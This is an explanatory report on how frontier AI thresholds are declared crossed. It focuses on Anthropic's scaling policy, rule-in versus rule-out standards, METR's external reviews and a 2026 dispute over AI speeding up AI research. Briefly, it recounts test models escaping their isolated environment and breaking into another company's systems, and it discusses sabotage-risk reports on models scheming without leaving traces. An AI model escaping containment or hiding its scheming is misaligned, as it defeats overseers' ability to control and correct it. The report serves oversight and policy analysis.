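# Who decides that a frontier AI threshold has been crossed

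## What a threshold is and what declaring it crossed involves

A frontier AI threshold is a stated level of capability, risk, computing power or use at which a policy or law calls for a specified response. The response might be tighter security around a model, limits on who can use it, a report to a regulator, or a halt. AI developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks, their policies on severe risks, in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, and nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. Governments have also written thresholds into laws and orders.

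Someone then has to declare that a particular model has reached the threshold. The documents are often much clearer about the threshold than about this step. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings the major developers together, still listed how to determine that a threshold has been crossed among the open questions in its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Under either definition, a model eventually stops being a frontier model as newer ones overtake it. It still has whatever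 dangerous capabilities it had before, so a threshold needs to be a fixed level of capability rather than a rank relative to other models.

### Four kinds of threshold

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, imposed reporting duties on developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act has a similar threshold at 10^25. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and two people who calculate it will rarely disagree. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also let developers build dangerous models below the threshold. The drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to guard against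 this in their May 2024 version, which also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do or help someone do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches it if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is closer to the actual worry than a count of operations, but it is also much easier to dispute, because the result depends largely on what counts as "meaningful".

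A risk threshold sets how likely a given level of harm can be before the risk is unacceptable. The clearest real examples come from outside AI. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues found no AI company with clear limits of this sort in 2024. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to decide mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, which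 matters a great deal if the company also decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

Some thresholds depend on how an AI system is used. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one for systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act on their own. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that model's test results and safety conclusions, Anthropic judged that this model and some earlier ones met that description. A company could cross such a threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more work and more access to sensitive assets. Most of the evidence would then be in the company's own records.

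### Measuring, interpreting, determining, acting

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and responding to it takes four steps, which public debate tends to treat as one. First, someone measures the model. Someone then works out what the measurement means for the threshold. Next, whoever has the authority makes the determination, which is the formal decision that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. Finally, someone acts on that decision.

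Anthropic's Claude 4 system card of May 2025, for example, reports a test of Claude Opus 4 against a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing that threshold would require a package of stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access, and another group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average scores were 25% without the model and 63% with it, a 2.53-fold improvement.

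Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. The measured improvement of 2.53 times falls in the acceptable range. It is also reassuring that every participant's plan contained critical failures, and that carrying out a plan, which takes materials and hands-on skill, is much harder than writing one. But the groups were small, and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If those margins are read as the plausible range of each average, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to about 6.3, which includes both 2.8 and 5.

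Interpreting test results always involves choices. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes how to turn a curve of success rates into a single capability level. The tester picks a cut-off, for example 10% success, and reads off the task difficulty at which the curve crosses it. A different cut-off gives a different level from the same data. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies a deeper assumption in such tests, that a model probably lacks a dangerous capability if evaluators cannot get it to perform tasks that stand in for that capability. This assumption could be wrong if the evaluators didn't try hard enough.

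Two honest people can accept every number in the trial and still disagree. The first holds that the model has not crossed the threshold because it scored 2.53 and the company had set the line at 2.8 in advance, and that moving the line after seeing the score would defeat the purpose of having one. The second answers that a score so close to the line, from groups of ten, cannot show that the model is on the safe side of it. They might even agree on the odds that the model is dangerous. Rechecking Deloitte's grades would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what to declare when the evidence is inconclusive.

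Anthropic called Opus 4's result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3" and applied new safeguards without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. In its announcement of the safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if later tests were reassuring.

One step can also happen without the others. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It released the related Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that in November Anthropic declared a different threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. In its system card, Anthropic stated that its newest model had not met that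 threshold.

The Mythos Preview card adds that where safeguards already keep the risk low, the company may analyse in less detail whether a threshold has been crossed, because less depends on the answer. This is reasonable enough for a company managing its own risk, but it leaves outsiders less analysis with which to check the company's judgment.

### Evidence from outside the developer

So far the developer has supplied nearly everything except Deloitte's grades. An outside finding is evidence about a model or developer that comes from someone other than the developer. There are six main kinds.

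- Commissioned tests, which a third-party evaluator runs by arrangement with the developer. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in this way before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.
- Government tests. The contents of one Anthropic system card include testing by the UK AI Security Institute and an exercise on biological risk with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
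- External reviews, in which a third party assesses the developer's written risk analysis and not the model. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support that claim. METR published both the original and an updated version of the review, with an appendix on how they differ.
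- Uninvited results, from academics and other researchers who work without the developer's agreement and usually with public information only. After the Opus 4 release, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI examined whether tests like Anthropic's really measure the risk of amateurs making biological weapons.
- Real-world incidents. On July 21, 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts. OpenAI's account is the developer's own evidence. Anything that Hugging Face recorded on its side would be an outside finding.
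- Staff disclosures, where an employee speaks for himself or herself. In September 2026, WDBO reported, an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. A resignation is weak evidence about any particular threshold unless the person brings facts along with the concern.

Access and independence are in tension. METR could see non-public material for its review because Anthropic shared it, while an uninvited researcher has no obligation to the company but may never see the test that mattered. All six kinds contribute to measurement or interpretation, but none is a determination. Whether the person making the determination has to look at them depends on the rules.

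### Who has to prove what

Two legal terms describe the disagreement over the 2.53. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inadequate. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be, such as "more likely than not" or "beyond reasonable doubt". A policy can be strict on one and lax on the other.

There are two ways to assign the burden of proof for a threshold. A rule-in standard counts the threshold as crossed only once evidence shows that the model has crossed it, while a rule-out standard treats it as crossed unless evidence shows that the model has not. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explained the rule-out approach to TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company couldn't exclude the possibility that its model was risky, though he said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

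Another result from the Claude 4 card shows that the choice of standard can change the determination. Anthropic tested its models on long virology tasks and set three score ranges beforehand. A score below 50% would count towards ruling the threshold out, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 72% on the second task. If someone had to decide on this score alone, with no further evaluation possible, the rule-in standard would give "not crossed" because the score is not above 80%, while the rule-out standard would give "crossed" because it is not below 50%.

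The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.635 on the same task, also in the middle zone. Anthropic wrote that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", though the score was also above the rule-out line. Anthropic had other grounds for clearing Sonnet 4, including an improvement of only 1.70 times in the weapons-planning trial. On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the rule-in line, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55, below it. Anthropic cited no line for Opus 4 and wrote only that its higher performance on both tasks increased the company's concern.

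Several writers want developers to bear the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators require positive evidence of safety instead of accepting an absence of clear evidence of danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses one form this evidence could take: a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It argues that developers are better placed than regulators to identify adequate safety practices, because the systems are new and change quickly and developers have most of the expertise.

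A developer may be unable to meet the burden of proof even when its model is harmless. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a single test result can shift belief. To illustrate, suppose a dangerous model produces a harmful answer once in 100 attempts. The chance that 1,000 independent trials produce none is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is strong evidence of safety. If the rate is once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 trials will produce no harmful answers about 90% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence of safety. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude short for the rare, catastrophic harms that thresholds mostly concern.

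A strict rule-out standard, which treats a threshold as crossed until tests show otherwise, could leave it "crossed" permanently because no test is good enough. How much harm that does depends on the response. Extra filters on questions about weapons will sometimes block a legitimate user, which is a tolerable downside of caution. If the response is to halt development, a false alarm does far more harm, and there is more pressure to find the model safe.

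As models improve, it has become harder to determine whether they have crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a threshold counts as crossed unless the developer can confidently rule it out, that concession comes close to an admission that the model crossed it. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview card put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out", as part of a shift towards assessing overall risk. The card also reported that the model had reached the top of many of the most objective tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff.

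With evidence of that quality, the rules around a determination carry much of the weight. Five questions bring them out, and they apply equally to a company policy, a summit pledge and a statute:

1. Who decides, and does the decision bind the developer?
2. What outside evidence must the decider consider, as opposed to being free to consider it?
3. What standard applies, meaning who carries the burden and how strong the evidence has to be?
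4. How can an outsider contest the result?
5. What follows from the determination, and can the same response follow without one?

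## Anthropic's policy: the company decides and outsiders comment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to carry out the policy. That version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

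### Two executives decide

The formal procedure centres on the risk report, which assesses the risks from all of Anthropic's covered models. Anthropic publishes it with redactions every three to six months. Company experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. They then send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that Anthropic set up with the power to elect some of the company's directors.

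In each report, the company must discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. The two executives approve that passage as part of the whole report, not in a separate vote. They receive any available outside comments, but no rule sets how much weight they must give those comments, and an uninvited researcher has no formal way to submit a finding.

The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose. Any company in a race will find that argument tempting, so requiring extra approval for it makes sense. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a "major role" in the decision. And if the executives find that a model falls short of a threshold, they don't need approval from either the board or the trust.

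The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust. The people who decide whether a model has reached a threshold therefore have a large say in where the threshold is. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. It explained that the automated research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

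The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects them to act as if an obviously risky model had crossed a threshold when it technically hadn't. That second prediction is to the companies' credit, but Mowshowitz would still prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count it.

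About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could find that a risk report was late or never reached the trust, but does not assess whether the two executives made the right decision. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. Until July 2026 the policy promised it to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic narrowed this because some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

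### When outside review is mandatory

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is too heavily redacted for a reader to meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic itself has concluded that it crosses the company's automated research threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare that the redactions go this far.

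Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with the board, and the trust must approve its choice. The reviewers must know a lot about tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The individuals who do the work cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic either, or a partner, relative or housemate there.

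Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. It can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The board and the trust normally receive a report after the executives have approved it, so a review on this timetable comes after the executives' decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

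The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is. They explain where they disagree with its main claims and recommend ways to reduce the risks further. They also judge the redactions, including whether the hidden material matters to any of their disagreements. They may not reveal confidential information such as a model's size or cost, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. However, the rules do not oblige Anthropic to reply, or to reconsider its decision if the reviewers think it was wrong.

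The bigger weakness is that Anthropic has to get an independent opinion only after it has decided that a model has crossed the automated research threshold, although an outside opinion would be most useful in making that decision. If the company wrongly decides that a model has crossed, a reviewer will probably catch the mistake, and the result will have been some unnecessary precautions. The more dangerous mistake is to decide wrongly that a model has not crossed, and in that case the policy requires no outside review. The policy has a similar gap for models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed, but no deadline applies until it makes that determination.

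Zinner reported that Anthropic declared in November 2026 that this threshold, for automated research, had been met. The declaration was based on expected future models, not an existing one, which made the rule harder to apply. The review condition applies to a model that crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, review was still optional because no existing model had done so. But the policy also has a table of what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold, and the entry for automated research includes risk reports "subject to external review", with no mention of redactions. Going by the table, Anthropic must have its next report reviewed. According to a footnote, though, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, which supports the literal reading. If anyone inside the company raises the question, the Responsible Scaling Officer answers it.

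### Reviews that the policy did not require

Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review of all or part of a risk report, regardless of what Anthropic has concluded about its thresholds. This is the best answer to the circularity, but it depends on the trustees requesting a review, and the review can be private. According to Mowshowitz, they had not requested one of the August 2026 report. He thinks they should do so next time at the latest.

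Anthropic has also arranged reviews voluntarily. In February 2026, it wrote that its models did not yet require external review but that it was already running pilots. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. For that review, METR had its own measurement of how long a software task the model could complete, as well as non-public evidence from Anthropic.

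In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but METR's verdict in the updated review, which took the expected changes into account, was still negative. The comments evidently changed the text, but METR had no power to make Anthropic change its conclusion.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report and came out on November 5. The report dealt with models as of July 15, which was 16 weeks before the review. Four days after the review, Anthropic issued the system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.2.

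For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

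Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering for these reviews, but it could decline the next one, perhaps when it most wants to avoid a bad review.

### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic has twice changed the evidence it requires of itself. The 2023 policy relied on board-approved tests specified in advance. Testers were to use 1% of computing power for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. They also had to leave a sixfold buffer in scale between the current model and the threshold.

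A company can easily break rules this specific, and it is easy to check whether it has. When Anthropic reviewed the first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some specified tasks with others. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area the tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence. It judged that these lapses all posed minimal risk.

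In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a rule-out standard, which required it to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new standard was stricter because it put the burden of proof on the company, but it was vaguer about what would count as proof.

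The February 2026 rewrite again made the policy less specific about evidence. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer give much advance detail on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic's first risk report, published under this version, assessed catastrophic risk based on both what the models can do and the safeguards around them. A very capable model could therefore still get a low risk rating.

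Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. It makes eight main claims to support the conclusion that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", broadly the ability to scheme without leaving traces. Later claims are that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that various other harms would probably be mitigated. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the first one did. The claims alone implied "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" to allow for uncertainty.

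This is more informative than a list of test scores and shows more clearly how much is guesswork, but it is much harder for an outsider to check. In 2023, someone with access could have rerun the tests and compared the results with the company's threshold. To dispute the August report, a critic has to assess a long chain of judgments, some based on redacted evidence. Anthropic needs a well-informed outside reviewer more now that the standard depends more on judgment.

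### Safeguards without a finding

Claude Opus 4 was the main test of the 2024 standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which was then in force, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. To release Opus 4 with its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic needed a convincing case that the model was well short of the weapons threshold. The result of the weapons-planning trial was too close to the threshold to provide one.

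Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model. A rule-in standard would not have required them on the same evidence. Anthropic said it could introduce the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. A rule-out standard works best when safeguards are this affordable.

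Anthropic also decided what the safeguards had to withstand. On May 14 it revised the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered, where the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. This is plausible, but a company that decides both whether a threshold has been crossed and what safeguards must follow can reduce those requirements without changing the threshold.

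Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the risk was high, but this uncertainty gave other companies and governments little reason to act. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade them. Instead it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

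Anthropic took a related approach in February 2026 with Opus 4.6, which it had judged, despite its doubts, to be below the automated research threshold then in force. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to describe the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A company can publish a report or add a filter without settling whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it is much less likely to halt development while that question is open.

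### Why Anthropic will not bind itself alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risks from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 ended that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

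Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that some safeguards may be impossible for a single company, citing a report by RAND, a research institute. The report found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

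Anthropic still makes a few conditional promises to delay. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, it will match their level of protection, again delaying if necessary. Both promises depend on Anthropic's own view of whether a model is highly capable, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

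Anthropic can also pause for any other reason. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No outsider could have ordered that pause under the policy, and none can prevent Anthropic from ending it.

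In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The research organisation GovAI was more forgiving. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency, though one that still rests largely on self-reporting. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it thought a company should be honest about its constraints and drop commitments it won't follow in practice.

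Honesty about constraints is a good reason for Anthropic to drop a promise it could not keep, but a weak one for it to judge its own models. The collective action problem applies to how a developer responds when a model crosses a threshold, because a developer that halts alone may lose its place at the frontier. A developer that lets someone else determine whether the model has crossed the threshold gives up some secrecy and perhaps some time, but can still choose its own response.

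Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy says that ideally, third parties would probably govern all the leading developers, deciding which ones must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. In the meantime, auditors or standards bodies might do some of this by voluntary agreement. For now Anthropic treats external review as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. That justifies starting small, but reviewers will not gain experience of the hardest decisions if companies consult them only after deciding.

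## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's automated research threshold

Anthropic's automated research threshold serves as an early warning that AI has begun to speed up AI development. In February 2026 the company found that its newest model was below the threshold then in force. In November it published a system card in which it found that its newest model had not met the current threshold. The next day it told prospective shareholders that the company had met it. METR, which had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, thought the company might have crossed the threshold as early as July.

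### Two ways to cross

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at either a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace at which AI improves. In November Anthropic thought that even its newest released model was not close to replacing those staff, so the dispute was about the doubling.

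A doubled pace means as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two. In the policy's example, a measure of progress that normally grows 9-fold in a year would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Growing 18-fold would not be enough, because on this definition it is only about 1.3 times the baseline pace.

The policy warns that doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how much the two can differ. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic. She treats AI capabilities as the product of training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and better algorithms.

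Suppose that in the 9-fold example compute and algorithms each contribute 3-fold growth a year. If compute keeps growing 3-fold, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold growth to reach 81, which is three years of growth at their old pace in a single year. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery without extra compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is about four to nine times, which she then raises to perhaps ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. She stresses that this is very uncertain, but on any of these figures Anthropic's staff could become several times more productive without the company meeting the threshold.

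Anthropic revised the threshold's wording twice during the dispute. In April it clarified what it had meant by AI doubling the rate of progress, and said that the substance had not changed significantly. The July version, as Zinner explains, compares the current pace of progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.

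Because of the second baseline, a speed-up that only offsets a slowdown does not count. If good ideas became harder to find, human researchers alone might achieve 3-fold progress a year instead of 9-fold, but still achieve 9-fold with AI's help. AI would then be doubling their pace, since two years of 3-fold progress also give 9-fold, but the company would be moving no faster than it used to. Excluding this case makes sense if the worry is that AI will improve faster than people can make it safe, because people would have as much time as before. But it also means AI could be doing a large share of Anthropic's research before the company meets either part of the threshold.

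It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic does not have to wait until the doubling has happened, because the policy's wording is "observe or expect".

### From February to August

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey on how people used the model.

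In its May review, METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but that more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The lack of public reports is fairly weak evidence about AI research in particular, because a company could automate much of its own work without telling anyone. Still, Anthropic seems to have been right in February, though mostly for reasons that were not in its report.

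METR's other main criticism, which matters more for what came later, was that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. A survey about whether a model can replace people won't show that the same people are now making twice as much progress in a year. METR also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

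Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report, which described the situation on July 15, that AI was making its research significantly faster. The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's production systems. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed that its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

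*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) uses METR's account to compare Anthropic's public statement with the private version, which METR also saw. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

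METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be about 76-fold progress a year, against the 81-fold needed. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and this seems right, because someone who reads "less than a factor of 2" can't tell whether the company means 1.2 or 1.97. The public statement did match Anthropic's best guess, and the private version gave a reason to think the true figure was lower. But the public statement left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which is what readers most need to know from an early warning.

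In its November review of this part of the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also found that "it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." These findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. As Zinner notes, METR added that most of the relevant researchers, its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

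Anthropic's next statement, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, was less informative. The company again rated the risk from automated research as low. It said the model was well below its human researchers in ability and that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". METR's testing of the model was consistent with this. But if the current trend is close to a doubling, the company could cross the threshold even though the model's effect is in line with that trend.

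### METR's estimate

METR's main study, the independent assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

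Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models for this study, and relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed. An outsider with the same records could have repeated the calculations, but would also have had to trust that the records were accurate.

The unreleased models made a real difference to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the results from the released models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Adding the unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace look more likely and raises the estimate from about 1.7 times the old pace, the figure in an earlier system card,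 to about 1.9 times.

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to model task difficulty. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

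METR got just 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Weighing the index with other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. If the old pace was 9-fold a year, that range runs from about 17-fold to 729-fold a year. The twofold figure made the news, for example in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but the range around it includes both a modest speed-up and one far beyond the threshold.

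The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters, because AI does especially well on these tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. A researcher who has finished an experiment must still decide what to try next, and it is less clear how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at that.

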